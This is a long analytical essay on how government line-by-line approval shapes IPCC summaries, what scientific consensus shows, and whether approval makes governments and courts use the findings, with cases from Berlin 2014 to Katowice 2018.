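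Several scientists who had worked on the report spoke publicly about the dispute, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Stavins, who had drafted the section on international cooperation, published his letter of complaint to the IPCC's leaders along with the missing text. He thought governments had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable, and that this had damaged the summary's scientific integrity. David Victor and colleagues published the deleted figures in the journal *Science* and similarly objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. But Victor stressed that the full report was unchanged, and he thought it impossible to separate the IPCC's conclusions from policy.

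Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx defended the result, arguing that the authors' involvement had kept the approved text consistent with the chapters and therefore scientifically credible. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors thought that the IPCC should face up to the political implications of its work. They wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes an IPCC report from other technical reports.

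These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Edenhofer and Minx defended the accuracy of the text that remained, while Stavins and Victor objected to what governments had removed. Both can be right. Even if every sentence in the Berlin summary was accurate, it didn't show ministers which countries' emissions were growing. Dubash argues for involving governments in general, which doesn't show that this particular cut was justified.

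A dispute like the one in Berlin arose in 2022 over the summary of the next emissions report. The draft included a figure comparing investment in cutting emissions with the amount needed, with countries sorted into "developed" and "developing". The United States objected to those labels, China rejected a version without them, and the figure came out of the summary. "We are losing this figure potentially because of four words," the co-chair said. The same labels stayed in the text, where nobody had to specify which countries they covered. The figure remained in the technical summary.

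### The "root cause" dispute of 2023

Stories about approval sessions can become less accurate as people repeat them. In March 2023, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the synthesis report, which brings together the whole sixth assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes a journalist's account that Finland tried to say fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out of the summary.

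The journalist was relying on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with access to the plenary, but its *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) gives a slightly different account. Delegates were discussing a paragraph on the cost of ways to cut emissions. Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked to add that solar and wind power were now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Finland remarked that the use of fossil fuels was the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia then strongly opposed "inclusion of the sentence", which most naturally refers to Denmark's sentence about prices. The Bulletin's reporters don't mention any proposal to add Finland's remark to the summary.

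The authors offered a compromise saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. India thought even this favoured developed countries, but governments approved it. So Saudi Arabia did help to keep out a plain statement unfavourable to fossil fuels, although that statement was about their price, and the summary included a vaguer version.

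The table gives five other disputes that the Bulletin's reporters recorded at that session. (A "carbon budget" is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit.)

| Subject | What governments wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A figure tracing the steps from emissions to warming | France and 15 other countries wanted to add it; Saudi Arabia, India and China were opposed | Left out |
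| Emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure, which would exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C | Saudi Arabia wanted to add "without additional abatement" | Added |
| When past emissions occurred | India and five others wanted the share from before 1990 as well as the share since | Both shares given |
| Carbon dioxide at its highest level in at least two million years | India wanted to delete this; 19 governments objected | Kept unchanged |
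| Emission cuts needed by 2035 and other dates | China wanted to remove the 2035 figures from a footnote, then suggested a table of all the figures | Table added |

The disputed figure on emissions and warming is probably a better example of obstruction than the "root cause" remark. A large group wanted the figure, three countries didn't, and a huddle could not agree. When France raised it again on the last day, Canada and Luxembourg regretted that there had been no time to discuss it. But the table also shows some governments defending the authors' text against others, so it is misleading to describe these sessions as a contest between scientists and governments.

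### What the sessions are for

Line-by-line approval is meant to do more than produce a clear summary, which a good editor could do at lower cost. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022, describes approval as a way of turning scientific facts into diplomatic ones. Governments that have agreed to a sentence are expected not to dispute it later in the treaty talks. They also accept the findings as their own because they took part in approving them.

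Approval gives governments only limited ownership of the text. After approving the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put a statement in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Approval commits a government to letting the text stand, but not to agreeing with it or acting on it.

Hughes sees the sessions as an extension of the treaty negotiations. Many of the delegates also work on the treaty, and they read each sentence considering how another country might use it there. This helps explain why they care so much about single words, and why the worst fights are about who is responsible for emissions rather than whether the climate is warming.

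Approval also gives some countries a late chance to influence a report that people from elsewhere have written. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third. An author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developing countries play a bigger role at "the back end" because they have much less ability to shape the report at "the front end". This is a good argument for giving such countries a say, and it makes some of what exhausted authors see as obstruction look more reasonable.

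However, the countries with the fewest authors often don't use this chance. Hughes counted the interventions that the Bulletin's reporters noted when governments approved the three working group summaries of the sixth assessment. The European Union and its members made 24%, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent a single delegate, who can't sit in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Some small states still have an effect. Three Caribbean countries made 6% of the interventions, often in support of the authors.

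### What approval does to a text

Approval most often adds detail, and it can lengthen even findings that powerful countries dislike. In 2013 the summary on the physical science introduced the idea of a carbon budget. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2021) reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions behind it, and that this was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass. The scientists had expected opposition and had prepared the chapter carefully. By Mach's count, the passage grew from 145 words to 275 during approval.

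Governments also add qualifications, though less often. Their share in Mach's coding is small, but even a few can matter a lot if they affect the sentences people will quote. Some are fair. Researchers did have few studies of overshoot, and readers should know that. Others owe more to pressure or fatigue than to evidence. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that during late-night drafting, "at 4 am you just say yes". Another described moderating conclusions under pressure from governments despite having enough evidence to stand by them.

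Omissions are rarer but do more damage, because a reader can discount an unnecessary caveat but can't see that a figure is missing. They are also hard to count, because authors commonly censor themselves while drafting, as O'Reilly and colleagues found, and drop statements that seem unlikely to be approved. Mach's comparison would count some of these omissions as the authors' own revisions and miss any made before governments saw the draft.

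None of the cases above shows that governments falsified the summary, in the sense of making it contradict the chapters. The most worrying evidence concerns levels of certainty. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried and failed to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. Later that year, at the session on impacts, an author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of another finding, though Hughes notes that accounts of this incident differ. If it happened as reported, the summary presented governments' preferred level of confidence as the scientists' judgement, which comes close to falsifying it.

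Berlin made it hard to believe the 2007 claim by John Houghton, a former co-chair of the physical science group, that governments had made no changes for political reasons. A politically motivated edit can still leave a sentence true, and the authors' veto seems fairly good at ensuring that it does, but the veto doesn't help when a finding is removed altogether. Readers who want to know what the IPCC's authors concluded about which countries are responsible for emissions, or who should pay to cut them, need to read the chapters.

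## What consensus among experts shows

A team of authors has to agree on each conclusion in a chapter of an IPCC report, though governments don't negotiate the chapter. Readers usually treat the team's agreement as a reason to believe the conclusion, but how good a reason it is depends on how the authors came to agree.

### Two kinds of agreement

An expert consensus exists when each expert has judged the evidence and reached the same conclusion, whereas a negotiated consensus requires only that the participants have stopped objecting to the text, whatever they believe. Outsiders often can't tell which kind they are reading, since neither text shows any dissent.

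Expert consensus is evidence about the subject. If a hundred glaciologists examine the measurements and all conclude that a glacier is shrinking, the simplest explanation for their agreement is that it is shrinking. That explanation becomes less convincing if they all used the same faulty survey, or if doubters would have lost their jobs.

A negotiated consensus mainly shows what wording the negotiators will accept. It is also some evidence about the subject if a negotiator who wanted to reject a sentence, and could have, accepted it. In 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on warming unequivocal, but gave way once the sentence referred to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system" (O'Reilly, in De Pryck and Hulme 2022, *Part IV*). When an oil exporter accepts a sentence like that, the evidence for it is probably hard to dispute. But if a negotiated text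 leaves out a topic, readers can't infer that the experts had nothing to say about it.

Scientists negotiate among themselves too. Hulme points out in the same book that people who know the IPCC well disagree about what its consensus represents. Some think it is the minimum that nearly all scientists accept, and others think it describes the full range of expert opinion. Guidance for the sixth assessment told authors to seek the full range of views but didn't explain how.

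### Forty-one experts and a vote

One argument for trusting a large group of experts rests on a result in probability named after Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 41 experts vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently, so one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

The majority is right if at least 21 experts are right. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

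C(41, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(41 − k)

where C(41, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from 41. Adding up the results for every k from 21 to 41 gives about 0.90, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. As a rough check, the average number of correct experts is 41 × 0.6 = 24.6, and the standard deviation is about 3.1. The majority goes wrong only when that number drops to 20 or below, which is an unusually bad draw.

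Now suppose that half the time all 41 follow one shared source, such as an influential dataset, which is itself right 60% of the time. On those occasions their 41 votes contain no more information than one vote. The rest of the time they judge independently, as before. The majority is then right

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

of the time. Eleven fully independent experts would do equally well. Adding more experts doesn't help much, because even a million of them could not get above 80% while they followed the shared source half the time.

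The model also implies, oddly, that a unanimous vote can be less reliable than a split one. If each expert is right only 60% of the time, the chance that 41 independent experts all vote the same way is less than one in a billion. A unanimous vote therefore almost certainly means that they followed the shared source, so it is right only 60% of the time, while the majority in a split vote is right 90% of the time. Unanimity is much less suspicious on easy questions. If each independent expert were right 99% of the time, all 41 would be right together about two times in three.

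The model assumes that experts do better than chance. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 10% of the time. It also leaves out that real experts differ in ability, and that they talk to each other, which can correct mistakes or spread them. They usually share some but not all of their data and models, and many of their questions, such as how far the sea will rise, don't have a yes-or-no answer. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, adds that it is unclear how to tell whether a real group meets the theorem's conditions.

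### Conditions for trusting a consensus

Philosophers have therefore looked for other signs that a consensus comes from knowledge. Aviezer Tucker would trust a consensus if the group is large, nobody coerced it, and its members share no interest or ideology that would explain their agreement. Miller objects that people are subject to so many influences that they will agree on some things by accident. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and this coincidence is no evidence that they are right.

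Miller's own conditions are that the experts use the same standards, that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group is socially diverse. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several types of study, all funded by tobacco companies. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that stricter methods of assessing evidence can substitute for social diversity, and that too much diversity makes agreement harder.

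Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, evaluates the process by asking whether a group considered all the available evidence, assessed it on several criteria, and narrowed the range of reasonable beliefs. In 2006 the Public Health Agency of Canada brought together virologists, physicians and other specialists to settle whether influenza spreads by touch or over long distances through the air. Stegenga judges that they met the first two criteria but not the third. Miller objects that, on accounts like this, the evidence alone justifies the conclusion, so the existence of a consensus gives no extra reason to believe it. A minister who can't assess the evidence would then get little help from the consensus.

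Miriam Solomon sets the strictest condition for consensus. She thinks scientists should divide their support among rival theories in proportion to their empirical success, so full consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes. Oreskes (2008), in *The devil is in the (historical) details*, objects that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's own ideal case.

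*Should We Aim for Consensus?* (Beatty and Moore, 2010) rejects unanimity as a test because it discourages open disagreement. Beatty and Moore would judge a conclusion by the quality of the discussion behind it, which they think improves when there is a minority that the others can't dismiss. The members would agree that the discussion was adequate and that its conclusion could stand as the group's view, even if some still disagreed with it. But outside interests can supply a minority. Oreskes points out that people have used dissent as a political tool against the evidence on tobacco and climate.

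A government that can't judge the science can still check some of these conditions. It can find out who took part, who paid them, and whether different methods gave the same answer. It is much harder to learn whether the members gave a doubter a proper hearing.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

The best-known dispute about IPCC consensus concerns the sea-level projections in its 2007 physical science report. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In the decade before the report, researchers saw parts of it changing much faster than their models predicted. In 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up and the glaciers behind it sped up, and the models could not reproduce either event.

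*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options the IPCC had for estimating sea-level rise. It could use the ice models and explain their faults, present several simpler estimates side by side, or give a range that left out any speed-up in ice flow and call it a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to calculate what it could and add a small amount for ice flow, assuming that the flow would stay roughly constant through the century. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by about 2100. The IPCC's 2001 range had been 9 to 88 centimetres, so the range narrowed just as scientists were losing confidence in the ice models.

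In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. According to the extracts in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, they complained that the summary made the chapters' caveats cryptic or left them out, so policymakers focused on the numbers. The 2001 summary had included a figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution to sea-level rise, but the 2007 physical science summary didn't mention West Antarctica.

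The models used in ozone assessments before 1985 left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers discounted. Those reactions turned out to be the cause of the ozone hole.

The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science group, replied with colleagues in *Science* in January 2008. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises their letter, which called several of the criticisms misleading. According to Skeptical Science, they argued that the report had openly stated that scientists could not agree on how much fast ice loss might add. The report's summary did warn that ice flow increasing in step with warming would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range, and that larger values could not be excluded. Several of the authors later told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with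 the information available.

This defends the authors' honesty better than it defends their table. Someone designing a sea wall needs a number, and the 59 centimetres at the top of the table left out the process most likely to make it too low. People quoted that figure without the warning. The critics had a practical alternative, since labelling the range a probable lower bound would have required no new research.

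Nobody will know until about 2100 whether the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was too low. RealClimate (2010) noted that several assessments outside the IPCC, including one by the Dutch Delta Commission, had by then concluded that the rise could exceed a metre. These assessments could draw on papers published after the IPCC's deadline, so this doesn't prove that the IPCC should have reached the same conclusion in 2007.

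The IPCC changed its approach in later reports. The table shows the main range across all emissions scenarios. (The starting years and the definitions of the range differ somewhat between reports.)

| Report | Main range for about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Separate figure for West Antarctica in the long term |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Future speed-up left out of the range, with a warning in the text |
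| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Collapse of parts of Antarctica could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Rise approaching 2 metres not ruled out with very high emissions, at low confidence |

Readers also misunderstood the 2013 range. Church, Clark and colleagues, who had worked on that report's sea-level projections, wrote to *Science* that the top of the "likely" range was not a worst case. They said they didn't have enough evidence to put probabilities on higher levels. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a figure for the extreme case despite low confidence in it, and governments approved a summary that included the figure. So the 2007 omission was not an inevitable result of the IPCC being intergovernmental.

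### Do scientists err towards caution?

The climate scientist James Hansen thought the ice-sheet case was part of a wider pattern, which he called "scientific reticence" (Hansen 2007). He warned that too much caution is dangerous when ice sheets may be unstable. Brysse and colleagues extended the idea, arguing that scientists generally err "on the side of least drama" because they demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

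Brysse and colleagues draw their main evidence from comparing old IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the models projected. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Brysse and colleagues report some results that don't fit this pattern of underestimation. The 1990 report projected more warming than occurred, later temperature projections were about right, and the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of a later group of experts.

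They explain the pattern by pointing to what happens to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf. NASA then became more cautious about press releases. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports. If so, the published figures were partly a negotiated consensus, even though the critics whom the IPCC authors feared were not present.

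The evidence suggests a general bias, but it is limited because there are few cases and some of the studies use the same measurements. Several of the errors involve melting ice, so one fault in the models might explain more than one of them, like the shared source in the voting example. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the 2013 paper, so that paper isn't an independent second opinion on the ice sheets.

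The claim that the IPCC understates climate change is mainly about its physical science reports. The impacts group's best-known mistakes, in its 2007 report, overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers and African harvests, so the truth is not always worse than what the IPCC publishes.

### Stating confidence

One remedy is to state how sure the authors are of a conclusion when publishing it. The IPCC does this with a standard vocabulary it calls "calibrated language". Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence and the agreement among experts, as the InterAcademy Council recommended, and combine the two into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also estimate a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%.

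Confidence and probability are different. A person can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The 2021 report assigned low confidence to the two-metre figure because the processes were poorly understood, and a reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "improbable" will misread it.

The vocabulary helps readers notice weak evidence, and the 2010 guidance encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large effects. But the people who rate the confidence are the ones whose agreement is in question. O'Reilly notes that the IPCC generally doesn't assess "judgement uncertainty", the uncertainty that arises because a different group of experts might have reached another conclusion. Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data.

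Governments also argue over the vocabulary. In 2021 Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" in one sentence, saying that "dominant" was not an approved IPCC term. Germany argued for leaving confidence terms off plain statements of fact. O'Reilly suspects that authors now use more of this language partly because they expect such challenges.

### Recording dissent

A panel can also publish its disagreements. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, proposes that when members of a scientific group can't agree, the majority should write the main report and the dissenters should publish their reasons alongside it, as the US Supreme Court does. Readers could then see which assumptions divide the two sides, and the majority would have to write more carefully because the dissenters might reply in print.

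In the Many Smiles Collaboration, psychologists from 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The members included supporters and critics of the theory, and they agreed in advance that dissenters could publish their views with the results. In the end, the members were able to describe their differences in the main paper. The organisers thought the agreement had reassured members that they would get credit even if they disagreed.

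Experts may not use a procedure for dissent even when they have one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and allowed minority reports. Only three of the panels' more than 160 reports included one. Perhaps the members usually agreed, or didn't want to disagree in public. The IPCC also allows differing views on its summaries, but hardly anyone uses the option.

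Publishing dissent also has a drawback. Dang mentions evidence that even modest scientific disagreement reduces public support for environmental policies, which would give an industry reason to want a friendly expert on the panel. Dang answers that a panel whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth is less likely to produce fringe reports. That is probably right, but it makes the choice of members even more important.

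### Asking each expert separately

Expert elicitation avoids much of the pressure to agree because each expert gives probabilities separately. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended it for the ice sheets in their 2007 critique, and the IPCC's 2010 guidance allows authors to base probabilities on formal surveys of experts. Bamber, Oppenheimer and three colleagues (2019) used the method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, for which they questioned 22 ice-sheet specialists.

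Each expert estimated quantities including snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, with 2°C and 5°C of warming. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate that the truth was equally likely to fall above or below, a low value that it had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

The experts also answered test questions from their field whose answers the researchers knew. About nine in ten of the true answers should fall between an expert's low and high values. Experts whose ranges were reliable in this way and reasonably narrow got more weight in the combined result, while those who were confident and often wrong got little or none.

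The table shows the combined estimates of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100.

| Warming | Middle estimate | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the total sea-level rise, including the expansion of seawater and the melting of other glaciers, had at least a 5% chance of exceeding two metres. The IPCC drew on this study in 2021 when it assessed the extreme case.

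These numbers are still opinions. Good answers to test questions don't prove that someone can predict how an ice sheet will behave in 2100. The experts have also read the same papers and used similar models, and weighting can't remove an error they all share. A combined figure can hide two camps with very different views, so it helps to publish the individual answers too. But a 5% chance of a two-metre rise is more useful to someone planning a sea wall than a statement that larger values can't be excluded.

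Experts' separate answers may not always be more accurate than those they reach through discussion. Miller cites psychological studies in which critical discussion brought groups closer to the truth, and others in which it pushed them towards extremes. An elicitation can combine discussion with separate answers by letting experts discuss the evidence before they give their numbers in private.

### Do independent panels avoid these problems?

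A panel that doesn't need governments' approval avoids their objections to its wording, but its members may still hide their disagreements. Stegenga retells the historian John Beatty's account of a panel that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in the 1950s to advise on how much radiation people could safely receive. Its chair, Warren Weaver, encouraged its geneticists to convey certainty and agreement to the public. Their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a thousand, but the published report claimed that there was "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions".

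The geneticists concealed their disagreements partly because the Atomic Energy Commission, which had nuclear tests to defend, had been using such disagreements to dismiss their warnings. The panel also wanted to issue its guidance before the commission or anyone else did. Concern about how a government agency would use the disagreements thus influenced the text, even though no government could veto it.

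Timing can also be a problem for independent panels. Miriam Solomon argues that the NIH's medical panels usually met either before there was enough evidence to settle a question or after the answer was clear. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such panels can still help with practical questions that ordinary research doesn't address, and can explain the reasoning behind their answers. These are good reasons to hold panels, but they don't make the panelists' agreement further evidence for their conclusions.

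Independence makes some of the remedies easier to adopt, because a panel that controls its own text can publish a minority report or a table of individual probabilities without a plenary's approval. But it still has to choose to publish them, and a rule that admits only findings with broad consensus, like the one the UN AI Panel has adopted, could lead it to leave out the possibilities that experts disagree about most.

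## Whether governments must approve findings before they will use them

A panel that controls its own text can publish its disagreements, but that does little good if ministers ignore the result, as defenders of government approval think they probably would. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that all the world's governments had approved its latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck quotes this speech and also quotes Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who ran the IPCC's working group on impacts and called shared ownership "a key contribution to the influence of IPCC reports".

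This ownership argument combines four claims:

1. Governments need an agreed set of facts before they will act together on a problem.
2. They don't treat findings as common ground unless they had a part in producing them.
3. Approving a summary binds a government to its findings, so that it can't reopen them in later negotiations.
4. No cheaper procedure has the same effect.

If governments need only shared facts and a part in producing them, it could be enough for officials to commission a report and comment on the drafts. To justify line-by-line approval, its defenders also have to show that it commits governments to the findings and that no less demanding process would.

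### How governments and courts have used IPCC reports

The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate treaty two years later. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said the treaty reflected the report's findings "to a large extent". Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty talks, told Agrawala that the treaty would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought the panel's intergovernmental status had educated many officials about climate change and made them readier to negotiate. Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee, so this is an insider's view. His account also doesn't separate the effect of government approval from that of the meetings and drafts that came before it.

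Governments cited the IPCC more directly at Cancun in 2010, when they recognised that deep cuts in emissions were needed, "as documented in the Fourth Assessment Report", to hold warming below 2°C. They chose the 2°C limit themselves and used the report to support the cuts.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and to act on the best available science. The 1.5°C figure came more from campaigning by small island states than from any IPCC summary. Researchers had published little about 1.5°C by then, and governments asked the IPCC for a report on it at the conference that set the goal. Between 2013 and 2015, however, negotiators had questioned IPCC authors and other experts in a series of meetings. The two facilitators of those meetings wrote their own report, which governments did not approve line by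 line, and concluded that people should not regard 2°C of warming as safe.

The best example for the ownership argument is the 2023 Dubai climate conference, where governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Both figures are in a table that governments had added to the IPCC's synthesis summary that March, at China's suggestion. A delegation that had argued over the figures in March could hardly call them unfamiliar in December. But in the same Dubai decision, governments also called for tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. That target came from work by two energy agencies, the IEA and IRENA, whose reports had not gone through wording approval by the climate treaty's members.

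The International Court of Justice, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also relied on the IPCC in their advisory opinions on climate change, given in 2024 or 2025. A textbook supplement, IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), notes that the IPCC was the primary source for all three courts and that all three observed that "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts were necessary, a phrase from a summary that governments had approved.

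As Nadarajah (2025) reads its opinion, the law of the sea tribunal's reasons for relying on the IPCC included the review process, the stated levels of confidence and the formal endorsement by states. No state that made a submission challenged the IPCC's authority. Approval probably discouraged such challenges, since a government would look foolish telling judges that a summary it had approved was unreliable.

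The International Court of Justice quoted from the long chapters of IPCC reports as well as from the summaries that governments had approved. The judges explained in the court's opinion that they relied on the reports because the participants agreed these were the best available science. They cited one chapter's finding that developed countries had produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, against 28% for three developing regions together. Governments cut similar material from the Berlin summary in 2014. The judges also quoted another chapter's statement that 1.5°C of warming is not considered safe for most nations.

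The judges had other reasons to trust the IPCC. The General Assembly referred to IPCC reports in its request for the opinion. The judges also met privately in November 2024 with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*.

### Whether joint action needs shared facts

Governments have sometimes acted together before the science was settled. European and North American governments signed a treaty on acid rain in 1979, when Agrawala thinks the evidence was probably much weaker than the evidence on climate change in 1985. In 1987, governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

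Governments can't do without a common way of measuring. If one country counts emissions from its forests and another doesn't, neither can tell whether the other has kept its promise. The IPCC has supplied common methods for national emissions inventories since the 1990s. At the Katowice conference in 2018, governments agreed that all countries "shall" use its latest guidance when they account for their climate pledges, as Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018) reports.

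Joint action does require governments to agree on some facts. They need to agree on what a tonne of emissions is, and it helps if they agree that the problem is real, but they don't need to agree on everything in a thirty-page summary. Agreement on the facts also doesn't produce action by itself, since some governments accept the IPCC's findings and still license oil fields.

### Findings that governments had no part in

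The US Department of Energy objected in 1986 that government officials had not prepared the Villach report, and similar objections still come up. In September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, a report on warming beyond 1.5°C. Forty-four experts wrote it and another 44 reviewed it. At the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, that November, Saudi Arabia and its allies tried to keep any mention of the report out of the main decision.

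UA.News' *Scientists defend UN 1.5°C overshoot report at COP31* describes two objections. The Arab Group wrongly complained that the report had not been peer reviewed. A bloc that includes India and China wanted no references to reports from outside the UN climate process. Debra Roberts, one of the report's coordinators and a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, replied that the authors had followed the usual procedure for assessing research. She said the report differed from the IPCC's because governments had not reviewed the results.

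Meanwhile, a near-final draft of the conference decision described the IPCC's work as the most robust and complete assessment of climate science, according to Infobae's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026). The ownership argument predicts this contrast. However, the team behind the UNEP report pointed out that conference decisions do sometimes mention other UNEP reports and the work of the International Energy Agency. The lack of government review seems to have given opponents a convenient objection to a report whose subject they already disliked.

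Formal membership alone also doesn't make a government feel that it took part. Brazil and Mexico belonged to the IPCC when it finished its first report, but few developing countries had been active in the work. Both governments distrusted the IPCC and successfully pressed for the General Assembly to take charge of the treaty talks. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, advice for a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance, Hughes observes that about 120 governments attend a typical plenary but only around 40 take an active part. If governments gain a sense of ownership by doing the work of approval, most members have gained very little.

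Hughes also thinks that governments start to take ownership of an assessment well before they approve it. Officials who comment on a draft have to read it, consult other ministries and work out a national position, whether or not they have a veto.

### The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and the origin of IPBES

Biodiversity offers a before-and-after comparison. From 2001 to 2005, more than 1,300 experts working on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment examined how changes in ecosystems affect people. They found that people were degrading or overusing about 60% of the ecosystem services they examined, such as fisheries, fresh water and natural flood protection.

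Governments had endorsed the assessment through several environmental treaties and could comment on drafts, but no plenary of governments approved the summary. A board with members from UN agencies, treaty bodies, companies, environmental groups, indigenous peoples and others was in charge. This was meant to reach everyone who makes decisions about ecosystems, many of whom don't work for governments.

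Evaluators who reported to UNEP in 2006 praised the assessment's science but found little evidence of a significant direct effect on policy, especially in developing countries. However, it was early to judge, only a year after publication. The assessment's main idea, that ecosystems provide services whose loss has a cost, spread widely afterwards, and in 2010 governments included ecosystem services in the goals they set under the biodiversity treaty. This is a form of influence, but it is much harder to trace than a number in a conference decision.

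Disappointment with the uptake helped to produce IPBES. A consultation on a permanent scientific body for biodiversity began with French support in 2005 and merged with discussions about following up the Millennium Assessment. Governments met in Malaysia in 2008, Kenya in 2009 and South Korea in 2010, where they agreed in principle to create the body. They founded it in Panama in 2012, with a plenary of governments and line-by-line approval modelled on the IPCC.

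IPBES does seem to have reached governments better than the Millennium Assessment did. Governments approved the summary of its global assessment in 2019, and they cited that assessment in 2022 when they adopted new biodiversity targets. But in the same passage they cited a report that they had not approved line by line, written by the biodiversity treaty's own secretariat. IPBES also differs from the Millennium Assessment in ways unrelated to approval. It is permanent, it has its own secretariat, and governments can ask it for a report on a subject they are about to negotiate. The Millennium Assessment closed after publishing its volumes, so nobody was left to answer questions about them. It's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from approval.

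### What four governments did in Katowice

The claim that approval binds governments faced a hard test in 2018. In October, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. At the Katowice climate conference that December, almost every delegation wanted the members of the UN climate treaty to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it.

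At the 2018 UN climate talks in Katowice, delegates argued for two and a half hours over whether to "welcome" or "note" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed "welcome". Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks* reports that other governments reminded the four that the treaty's members had commissioned the report themselves. The meeting needed consensus, so four objections were enough to block the word. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), which transcribes the statements, notes that the four included the world's three largest oil producers.

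The American delegate repeated the country's October caveat that approval was not endorsement. The State Department said it would not welcome the report because this "would denote endorsement", according to Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. Saudi Arabia's senior negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that the report had scientific gaps. Governments eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use it.

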